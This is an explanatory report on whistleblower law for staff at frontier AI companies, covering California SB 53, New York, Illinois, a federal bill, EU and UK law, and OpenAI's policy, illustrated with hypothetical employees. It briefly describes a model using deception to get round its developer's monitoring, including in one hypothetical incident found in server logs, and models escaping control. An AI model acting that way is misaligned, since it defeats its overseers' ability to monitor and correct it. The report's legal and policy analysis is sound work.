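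The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to publish safety information about their models and to report serious incidents to the state. It also adds whistleblower protections to the Labor Code. These apply only to a covered employee, which means "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

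1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this causes death, injury or damage to property.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. The company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model uses deception to get round the company's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

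Under SB 53, Ruth, the hypothetical safety tester, is a covered employee because her job is to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A security engineer who guards the model's weights probably is too. Ruth gave her warning as part of her job, and some states protect such warnings poorly. But under SB 53 she has a stronger claim than a web developer who came across the same result, because the web developer isn't responsible for safety incidents.

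Many jobs fall somewhere in between. A researcher who mostly trains models but sometimes reviews safety tests might have to persuade a judge that she is "responsible" for the risk. She would have to guess whether the judge would agree before deciding to report.

### Which warnings count

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, commits a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

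Ruth's result fits the weapons category. Her company could still argue that its safeguards make the risk too remote to be "material". It could also point to an exception for information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. If the model only repeated a published textbook, she would have no catastrophic risk to report. She doesn't have to prove the company wrong on either point, but she needs good grounds for her belief.

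The definition leaves out many serious dangers. Suppose Ruth found that a chatbot encouraged suicidal users to harm themselves. Hundreds of people might die, but in separate incidents, which none of the listed categories clearly covers. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover a tester's concern about how the army lawfully uses a model.

The second ground is that the company has broken SB 53's safety rules. This may be more useful, because developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Ruth's company promises in its framework not to release a model with dangerous biological capabilities until the model's safeguards have passed a particular test, it breaks the law by releasing the model without running the test. Ruth can report that without estimating how many people might die.

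However, a company writes its own framework and can change it. SB 53 requires only that it publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If the company dropped the promise before the release, Ruth would have to base her claim to protection on the danger itself.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. In Bullock and Arnold's example, an employee's company misrepresents its test results. Those statements would now probably be illegal in California, so she would have a violation to report.

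### Who can receive a report

SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists or third-party evaluators.

The list oddly omits California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects reports of critical safety incidents, including from the public. If Ruth reported a violation to that office, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code would probably protect her, because that section covers reports to any government agency. If she reported a danger that broke no law, she would be safer using the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

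A report to a compliance department may also go to someone who isn't a permitted recipient. For example, a compliance lawyer who deals mainly with expenses and harassment may have no authority over Ruth and no responsibility for safety incidents. Ruth can avoid the problem by copying her manager on the report.

SB 53 does not protect a refusal to work. If an employee emails her manager that a model is too dangerous to release, the company can't punish her for the email, but it may be able to punish her for refusing to run the final tests.

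### Contracts and anonymous reports

A frontier developer may not make or enforce a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. A lifetime promise not to criticise the company, like the one in OpenAI's old exit agreements, could not stop Ruth from telling the Attorney General what she had found, though it might still stop her from telling the public.

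The company must also inform covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by notifying them in writing every year. If it chooses annual notices, it must make sure each employee receives and acknowledges one.

Developers above the $500 million threshold must provide a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who reports a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must also share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

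The anonymous reporting process that SB 53 requires gets a warning to the board even if a middle manager wants to bury it. But Ruth has two weeks before the release, and the directors might not see her report for three months. Her managers may also guess who sent it if only four people have seen the test result. The "right to warn" letter proposed an anonymous process that also reached regulators and an independent organisation, whereas SB 53 requires only one that reaches the company.

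Any covered employee who reports in good faith can use the channel, but the ban on retaliation protects only those with reasonable cause. An employee whose fear is sincere but unreasonable may therefore use the channel and lose her protection if the company identifies her.

### If the company retaliates

SB 53 uses the contributing-factor test and holds the employer to the same clear-and-convincing standard as section 1102.6. Ruth can also ask a court for an injunction while the case continues. The judge should grant one if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. Ruth could therefore be back at work long before a trial, but the order would not delay the model. The company could still dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her claim. If it said she had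 copied test logs, the two sides would again dispute whether that reason was a pretext.

The whistleblower section lets a court award legal fees to an employee who wins, but it does not mention back pay, damages or reinstatement. It preserves remedies under other state laws, so Ruth's lawyer would probably add a claim for wrongful discharge. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework or failing to report an incident, but not for retaliation.

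SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to investigate what an employee reports. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymized summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The reports themselves are exempt from California's public records law. The summaries should give some idea of whether staff use the law, although few reports could mean that staff see few dangers or that they are afraid to report them.

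### A contractor and a server engineer

Omar runs the same tests as Ruth but is self-employed. SB 53 protects "an employee". An early draft of the bill would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers, so a judge would probably conclude that the legislature left them out on purpose. If Omar warns the Attorney General about the model, the company can decline to renew his contract. Section 1102.5 also covers only employees, so he would need to show that the company should have treated him as one.

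Lucy, an employee who keeps the company's servers running, finds logs from three weeks ago in which a model used deception to get around its monitoring during ordinary work. The company knew about it at the time but has not told the state. If this was a critical safety incident, the company had 15 days to report it. Lucy isn't a covered employee, but section 1102.5 protects her if she reasonably believes the company broke that rule.

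Suppose instead that the company reported the incident on time and decided to keep using the model. Lucy and Ruth both think that decision is reckless. If they both tell the Attorney General, California law protects only Ruth.

| Who reports | A breach of SB 53 | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, safety tester | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | SB 53 |
| Omar, self-employed tester | Probably no protection | Probably no protection |
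| Lucy, server engineer | Section 1102.5 | No protection |

The narrow definition of a covered employee matters because people outside the safety team may see things its members cannot. It also affects the safety team, because a protected member may need an unprotected colleague to confirm what is in the logs, and that colleague may keep quiet.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed its own law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, in 2025. An early version of the bill protected whistleblowers, but the legislature removed those protections before the governor signed it. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) described the early version, and some later summaries still attribute its protections to the law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*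 (2026), the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, explained that his office thought New York's Labor Law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

Governor Kathy Hochul then complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she proposed replacing it with a near copy of SB 53 and that legislators negotiated some stricter terms. She signed the resulting amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027.

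The final text from the New York State Senate (2026) has no whistleblower protections. It repeats most of California's opening findings almost word for word, but omits the finding that whistleblower protections are a key instrument of transparency.

Bores was mostly right about the Labor Law. Section 740 would protect both Omar and Lucy if they worked in New York, and it sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. Once the RAISE Act is in force, section 740 will also cover New York employees who report breaches of the Act, because those breaches will be violations of law.

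However, New York's AI staff lack some protections because the RAISE Act left out the whistleblower section. The act does not require an anonymous channel or quarterly reports to directors, and section 740 does not require an employer to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. Ruth would be more likely to have a valid claim in New York than in California, but it might be harder to win.

### Illinois's SB 315

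Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026, with the approval of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The law takes effect in January 2027.

The whistleblower section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of California's, including the definition of a covered employee, the ban on contracts that gag employees and the anonymous channel. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of those who may receive reports. But it leaves out the contributing-factor test and the provisions for injunctions and legal fees, and the act gives no one the right to sue over a violation.

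A dismissed employee would therefore probably sue under Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends. The amendment forbids retaliation against any employee who in good faith discloses a breach of the AI law. The general act already protected employees who in good faith told the government, a supervisor or a board member about a substantial and specific danger. Lucy, who had no protection in California when she reported a danger that broke no law, would be protected in Illinois.

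SB 315 also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts reports that employees make under section 30 from the state's freedom of information law, but the whistleblower protections are in section 20. Someone might therefore be able to get a copy of a whistleblower's report through a records request, although other exemptions might still keep it confidential. Legislators could easily correct the section number.

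### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) as S.1792 in May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the main sponsor of the House version, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025).

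| | SB 53 | S.1792 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Frontier developers | Almost any employer engaged in commerce |
| People protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Dangers | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | A failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
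| Violations | Breaches of SB 53's safety rules | Breaches of any federal law connected with AI |
| Security | Only if the problem is one of the dangers or violations above | Any lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI |
| Outside recipients | California's Attorney General, federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement, the US Attorney General, members and committees of Congress |
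| Recipients inside the company | Someone with authority over the employee, or a covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | A supervisor, or anyone she reasonably believes can investigate or address it |
| Anonymous channel and notices | Required | Not required |
| Contracts | Cannot prevent protected reports | Cannot waive the bill's rights or force a dispute into arbitration |
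| Where to complain | State court | Department of Labor, then federal court after 180 days without a final decision |
| Remedies | Injunctions, legal fees, and remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation, legal costs |

The bill would protect Ruth, Omar and Lucy without requiring them to show that more than 50 people might die in a single incident. A colleague who found that a badly secured server would let a foreign government copy the model's weights could report it without waiting for a theft or identifying a law the company had broken.

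Ruth would also have to reasonably believe that the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. She would have an easy case if her managers had ignored the test result, but they have seen it and think the safeguards are good enough. The court would have to decide whether a competent tester could reasonably disagree. Under SB 53, she can report the danger itself, although the safeguards affect how serious it is.

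Elena, the invented engineer, earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity. If she won her case after a year without work, double back pay on her salary alone would be about $557,000. If the court also counted the equity that would have vested that year, she would get about $1.1 million, assuming the share price had not changed. The bill does not mention equity, so her lawyers would have to argue that it counts as back pay.

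Some of the bill's procedures need revision. It allows up to six years to bring a case in federal court, but an employee can go to court only after complaining to the Department of Labor. Those complaints follow the procedures of AIR21, the aviation law, which has a 90-day deadline. An employee who waited four months to complain could therefore lose her claim, even though the bill appears to give her six years.

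The bill has a similar problem with the burden of proof. It applies AIR21's contributing-factor test to complaints before the Department of Labor, but does not repeat it for cases in federal court. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act expressly applies the test in both places. Courts might apply the same test under the new law anyway, but a company could argue that Ruth must meet the harder "but for" test. Congress could prevent this dispute by adding a sentence that applies the contributing-factor test in federal court.

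The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of reporting. If Ruth broke a computer-access law to get evidence, her employer could argue that she had lost her protection. Like SB 53, the bill does not cover disclosure to the press or a refusal to work on a release.

### Where the bill stands

The bill went to the Senate's labour committee. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), but the bill was still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

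The bill competed with dozens of others that members of the two chambers had introduced by mid-September to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Support from both parties doesn't guarantee a bill time for a vote, and it can pass by unanimous consent only if no senator objects.

### Objections

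**Trade secrets.** A company may fear that an employee will give trade secrets to officials who don't protect them. SB 53 limits this risk by protecting employees only when they report to certain people, exempting those reports from public records requests, and requiring the state to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing a report to another government body. This is a reasonable compromise, though it means the public may never see the warning.

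SB 53 may give Ruth more freedom than section 1102.5, because SB 53's whistleblower section has no exception for trade secrets. But if she gave the Attorney General a confidential testing method to show that a lawful model was dangerous, the federal trade-secret immunity would not cover her, and S.1792 doesn't extend that immunity. The company might sue her even if it couldn't fire her.

No federal rule explains how a company should "appropriately respond" to a dangerous AI test result, so an employer could fairly complain that it can't tell in advance which internal arguments S.1792 would protect. But the bill would only stop the company from punishing someone who reasonably thought its safeguards were wrong. It would not penalize the company for the safeguards it chose, and a manager who is unsure whether a complaint is protected can avoid the risk by not retaliating.

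California sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but Ruth can't calculate whether an attack that hasn't happened would kill 40 people or 400. The threshold therefore mainly excludes dangers that are clearly smaller. A lawyer would probably spend more time on whether the risk in her case was "foreseeable and material".

**Duplication.** Bores's argument that existing law is sufficient holds up reasonably well in New York and would hold up in Illinois. It fails in California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, because section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that Congress has repeatedly passed whistleblower laws for particular industries, including nuclear power and aviation. That precedent supports a separate law for AI, though detailed safety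 rules backed the nuclear and aviation laws.

It is hard to tell how much companies shaped the whistleblower provisions. Route Fifty reports that California changed SB 53 significantly at the request of powerful AI developers, but this does not show that any of them asked legislators to exclude contractors. OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's law, but the law is a whole package of safety rules, so their support is weak evidence of what they think about its whistleblower section.

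Supporters of these laws have criticised them too. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) praises SB 53's internal channel and its notices to staff but thinks its protections fall short. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) call on Congress to expand the current federal proposals. S.1792 lacks several provisions Ganz and Koch asked for in their guide for legislators, including protection for some public disclosures, explicit compensation for lost equity, and temporary permission to stay for whistleblowers on work visas.

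In the text of SB 53, California's legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, might one day build models that pose catastrophic risks, and that the state might then need another law. For now, a tester at a start-up below the computing threshold has no protection under SB 53, no matter how dangerous her findings are.

### Could federal law displace the state protections?

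Federal law can override, or "preempt", state law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding some funding from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". The order could lead to lawsuits against California, but it did not repeal SB 53, which only Congress or a court can make unenforceable.

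S.1792 has no preemption clause, so if it passed, Ruth could probably use both it and SB 53. She might seek an injunction under SB 53 and double back pay under the federal law.

The greater threat to SB 53 is a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft would require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. It would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labour groups criticised that provision.

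Such a provision would probably override much of SB 53's transparency section, but its effect on the whistleblower section is less certain. An employee could argue that a ban on retaliation regulates how a company treats its staff rather than how it develops models. The company could reply that the section applies only to frontier developers and concerns the dangers of their models. Congress could settle the question by expressly preserving state whistleblower laws.

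General employment laws would be safer because they don't specifically regulate AI. Section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and most of Illinois's Whistleblower Act apply to every kind of employer. But losing SB 53's transparency rules would still affect section 1102.5, because an employee can't report a breach of a rule that no longer applies. The new federal duties would partly make up for this, since section 1102.5 also covers reports of federal violations. It would cover Lucy, for example, if she reported that her company had illegally hidden an incident from federal regulators.

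Ruth has more to lose, because if her company obeyed the new federal rules and still released the dangerous model, she would have no violation to report. SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic dangers, even lawful ones, is the part of California law that fits her case. If Congress displaced that protection without passing something like S.1792, she would have to rely on the general laws again.

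Even without a new act of Congress, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. If the Department of Defense hired Ruth's company to adapt a model and the contract forbade staff to discuss test results with state officials, SB 53 might not protect her report to California's Attorney General. She could still rely on the federal statutes for contractors' employees, but only if she reported to one of the recipients they list.

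## What do EU and UK law protect?

EU and UK law each give staff a protection that Ruth, the invented safety tester in California, lacks. In the EU, an employer that punishes someone for reporting a breach of the law has to prove that it had a good reason. UK law protects people who warn of danger even if nobody has broken a rule. But an American company can sell its model throughout Europe without giving its American staff either protection.

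### How the EU directive works

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. An employee therefore normally sues under her own country's law.

Suppose Ruth worked at her company's office in Munich. She would have three routes:

| Route | When the directive protects her | Deadlines for a response |
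|---|---|---|
| Internal channel, which companies with 50 or more workers must have | At any time | Acknowledgement within seven days, then feedback within three months |
| National authority | At any time, whether or not she has reported internally | Acknowledgement within seven days, then feedback within three months, or six in justified cases |
| Public disclosure | If she told an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if telling an authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing | None |

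Three months is too long for Ruth, whose company plans to release its model in two weeks. To go public before the release, she would probably have to rely on the exception for imminent danger, which mentions "a risk of irreversible damage". She would have a good argument if the company was about to publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall them. Her argument would be weaker if the model stayed on the company's servers, where the company could switch it off. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the directive for AI staff, warn that member states have implemented this exception differently, often with restrictions that make it a last resort.

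The directive covers far more people than SB 53. Omar, the self-employed tester, and Lucy, the server engineer, would both qualify. So would job applicants, former staff, shareholders and board members, as well as colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation for what a whistleblower did.

However, Ruth's report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the directive covers. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe her information is true, and she can report a breach that hasn't happened yet but is very likely to. She can also report conduct that complies with the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. Member states may provide more protection than this minimum. Ireland, for example, also protects workers who warn that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered.

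If the company fires Ruth, she has to show only that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for firing her. Under the American contributing-factor test, she must also first produce some evidence linking her report to her dismissal.

The outcome is less clear when an employer has mixed motives. In Daniel's case at the nuclear plant, the manager's note mentioned both the copied records and the complaint about the valves. Koivula and Koch write that the employer must show that its action was not related to the whistleblowing. On that reading, the company would lose because the note mentions the complaint. A court more lenient toward employers might ask only whether copying the records was a good enough reason to fire him.

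The directive also gives whistleblowers more protection than American law does when they gather and disclose evidence. A whistleblower isn't liable for obtaining the information she reports, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. She also isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of law. No contract can waive these rights or force her into arbitration over them.

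The directive protects reports but not refusals to work, so if Ruth declined to run the final tests, she would have to rely on ordinary German employment law. She would still be better off than an at-will employee, because German employers with more than ten staff generally need a valid reason to dismiss someone who has worked there for more than six months, although refusing to do her job might count as one.

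### What changed on 2 August 2026

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. Under its Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, the EU Whistleblower Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation". This provision took effect on 2 August 2026.

Before then, the directive covered a concern about AI only if it also fell into an area such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy or network security. It protected a tester who discovered that a chatbot was leaking customers' medical records, but might not have protected one who discovered that her company had skipped a risk assessment. AIWI, the non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, argued that the directive already covered the AI Act because the Act was itself a product safety law. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the European Commission was more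 cautious and warned that protection would not automatically apply until August.

The change matters because the AI Act's duties are broad. Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most powerful general-purpose models. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, these duties apply to any frontier company that has used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the company gets a waiver. This compute threshold is a tenth of California's.

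In Munich, Ruth could therefore report that her company had not done enough to reduce the risk of someone using the model to build a biological weapon. Even if the company's safeguards complied with the Act, she would keep her protection if she had reasonable grounds to believe they didn't. In the US, the same warning would probably be classified as a complaint about a lawful danger, which most general employment laws don't protect.

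Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the protection covers risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model. This could be a serious gap, since a company may use a powerful model for its own research long before selling it.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which did not postpone Article 87. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, but delays the main requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. People who test such software will have fewer breaches to report until then, but the delay doesn't affect Article 55.

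National law may be a bigger problem. Germany passed its whistleblower law so late that the EU's Court of Justice ordered it to pay €34 million in 2025. All member states had adopted a law by July 2025, but the Commission had found in 2024 that several of these laws fell short in the breaches they covered and the protection they gave against retaliation. Some countries may also be slow to add the AI Act to their lists of covered laws. An employee in one of them could argue that Article 87 of the Act applies directly, because the Act is a regulation and regulations don't need national legislation. It is uncertain whether a national court would accept this argument against a private employer.

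### The AI Office's reporting channel

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, opened a channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of these models, including contractors and shareholders, can use it. The office also accepts reports about certain other AI systems it supervises. Under the directive, a report to an EU body counts as a report to an external authority.

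A whistleblower submits her report through a secure online inbox without giving her name. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, she can use the same inbox to follow its progress and answer questions while remaining anonymous. The office aims to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. (The office's separate tool for general complaints is not anonymous.)

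AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says that only three staff members receive the reports and that they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing any identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which had advised the office on the channel's policies, considers the design promising but could not verify how well it works. If Ruth's managers in Munich guessed that she had sent an anonymous report, the directive would still protect her.

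The Commission's page for the tool gives no figures on how many people have used it, so there is little evidence about whether AI staff trust it.

The AI Office can do more with a report than most of the American recipients can. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from companies, evaluate their models itself and ask them to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion.

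The office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about safety, security and external testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An insider's report could be especially useful at that stage because it might show officials which documents to ask for or reveal that a company's answer was misleading.

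### What the Code of Practice adds

Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to signatories including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but Meta declined to sign.

In the terms Kodama and Chen quote, signatories promise not to retaliate "in any form" against a person who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if she has reasonable grounds to believe it is true. The examples given of retaliation include dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment. Signatories also promise to tell workers every year about their whistleblower policy.

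Unlike Article 87, these terms cover information about a risk whether or not anyone has broken the law. They also don't appear to depend on where the person works. But the Code is voluntary, and an employee probably can't sue under it. If Ruth's company punished her for contacting the AI Office, the office might treat this as evidence that the company wasn't following the Code, which could embarrass the company but wouldn't necessarily get Ruth her job back.

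### UK law and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The UK left the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive, so staff there rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protections to the Employment Rights Act 1996.

If Ruth worked in London, to be protected she would need to reasonably believe that her disclosure was in the public interest and tended to show one of six things, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, and a danger to the health or safety of "any individual". She could rely on the danger alone. She wouldn't have to estimate how many people might die, and it wouldn't matter that warning her managers was part of her job or that they had already seen the result.

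She would need to word her disclosure carefully, because the Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018) that a disclosure must contain enough specific facts to tend to show the problem. "This model is too dangerous to release" might fail that test, but a description of what the model did would probably pass.

The danger must also be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), which concerned a possible breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely" means more than possible. Ruth's company would say that a biological attack is improbable. She could answer that she only has to believe people are likely to be *endangered*, which can be true even if an attack probably won't happen. A tribunal could reasonably accept either argument.

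A worker who makes a disclosure to her employer has no further conditions to meet. To be protected when she tells an outside body, she must usually choose one from an official list and reasonably believe that her information is substantially true. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. In 2025 it did not include the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, so stricter conditions applied to telling the institute, as they do to telling a newspaper. She must not be acting for personal gain, the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances, and she must normally have raised the matter already or have reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The law relaxes these conditions for an "exceptionally serious" failure, which could well include help with a biological weapon.

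UK law can also protect some refusals to work. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef said he had lost his job after refusing to cook chicken that he thought was unfit to eat. The law protects employees who take appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons" from serious and imminent danger, and the appeal tribunal held that those persons could include members of the public. Ruth could use the same argument if she refused to run the final tests. She would have difficulty showing that the danger was imminent, because nobody may ever attempt the attack, whereas customers would have eaten the chicken that day.

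The hardest part of a British claim is often proving why the employer acted. A dismissed employee must show that her disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal, not just a contributing factor. Daniel could easily lose in Britain if the tribunal thought the copied records mattered more than his complaint. He might do better by suing the manager who decided to fire him, because he would then need to show only that his complaint materially influenced the decision. The Court of Appeal allowed this kind of claim in *Timis v Osipov* (2018).

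An employer may also separate what a whistleblower said from how she said it. A bank in London dismissed its head of financial audit, Ms Kong, after she challenged the head of legal over a contract template. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that the bank had fired her for how she had criticised her colleague, not for her concerns about the template. Her whistleblowing claim failed, although she won an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. The distinction is sometimes fair but risky for objectors, because it is hard to tell a colleague that her work is dangerous without questioning her competence.

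Compensation for whistleblowers who win has no limit, which would matter to an engineer with a lot of equity. An employee also has until seven days after her dismissal to ask for interim relief. If the tribunal thinks she will probably win, it can order the company to keep paying her until the full hearing.

Parliament has made only modest reforms. The Employment Rights Act 2025 confirmed that reports of sexual harassment can qualify for protection and provided for extending the deadline for tribunal claims from three months to six. In 2022, Baroness Kramer introduced a more ambitious bill to create an independent Office of the Whistleblower, but it did not become law.

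### A California employee whose company sells in Europe

Ruth's company has to obey the AI Act if it sells its model in the EU. The Act applies to providers wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. Ruth can use the AI Office's channel from San Francisco, but AIWI warns that she won't have EU protection against retaliation, because that depends on whether EU law governs her working relationship. An engineer on a German contract who spends a year in San Francisco would be covered, according to Koivula and Koch.

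California law would not protect her report to the AI Office. Section 1102.5 covers reports of violations of American law, not of the AI Act, and SB 53 does not list the AI Office as a permitted recipient. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only confidential reports to American officials and lawyers, so the company might also be able to sue her for sending the AI Office its testing methods. AIWI suggests that she might be protected through the SEC if the company had misled its shareholders, but she would have to report to the SEC separately.

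She could report the danger to California's Attorney General, a disclosure that SB 53 protects, and then to the AI Office. If the company found out about both reports and fired her, it would say it fired her for giving confidential information to a foreign regulator. It would still have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her for that alone.

She would be safer if a colleague in Munich sent the report to the AI Office. The directive covers breaches at any organisation a person deals with through work, so a tester at the German subsidiary could report the American parent company if she had learned of the result in her own job.

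## What do the AI companies' own policies promise?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy against retaliation. OpenAI's covers some people whom American law does not protect, such as contractors who warn about a lawful product. Other frontier developers publish much less. Every company applies its own policy and can rewrite it, and an employee in the United States who sued over a broken promise would probably lose.

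### OpenAI's policy in 2024 and 2026

OpenAI published its first Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, five months after its exit agreements became public. Staff could report a breach of law or company policy to a manager, human resources, the legal team or an anonymous hotline. OpenAI referred complaints about business decisions, including product launches, to the teams responsible for the subject. If Ruth, the invented safety tester, had complained about a lawful release, her complaint could have gone to the managers who had approved the release.

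In January 2026, OpenAI replaced this three-page text with a thirteen-page one that has a separate category for AI safety concerns. The category includes any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, third parties or society. Ruth would only have to reasonably believe that the problem needs more attention. She would not have to name a broken law or estimate how many people might die. Omar, the self-employed tester, and Lucy, the server engineer, would also qualify, because the policy applies to anyone who provides services to the company. As written, the policy protects all three more broadly than SB 53 does.

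OpenAI also strengthened its promise about outside reports. In 2024 it said only that it did not prohibit staff from contacting government agencies. It now promises not to retaliate against them for doing so, and it mentions Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline. Staff don't have to tell the company first. The promise doesn't cover reports to journalists, except where EU law protects public disclosure.

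The new deadlines are of limited use to Ruth. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days. After some investigations, it may also check 30 to 45 days later whether the person has suffered retaliation. But if Ruth raises an AI safety concern, OpenAI promises only to tell her when its review is over, so she has no deadline to point to before the release. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, although it may investigate if she reports that someone intentionally broke a safety rule.

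OpenAI's 2024 policy banned staff from trying to find out who had sent an anonymous report. The 2026 version doesn't repeat that ban. Instead, OpenAI promises to respect anonymity and explains that it cannot see the hotline metadata that would identify a sender. Ruth's managers might still guess that the report was hers, as they might with the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires.

The policy also lists misconduct that staff should report, including leaks to outsiders and taking documents out of the company's systems "unless protected by law". If Ruth copies test logs to support her warning, she may be committing misconduct under the same policy that protects the warning.

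The non-profit AIWI found in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new policy at least partly addressed eight of the thirteen recommendations it had made about the old one. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision when it received the recommendations. AIWI's remaining criticisms include that the policy offers no appeal and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders.

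### Anthropic's policy

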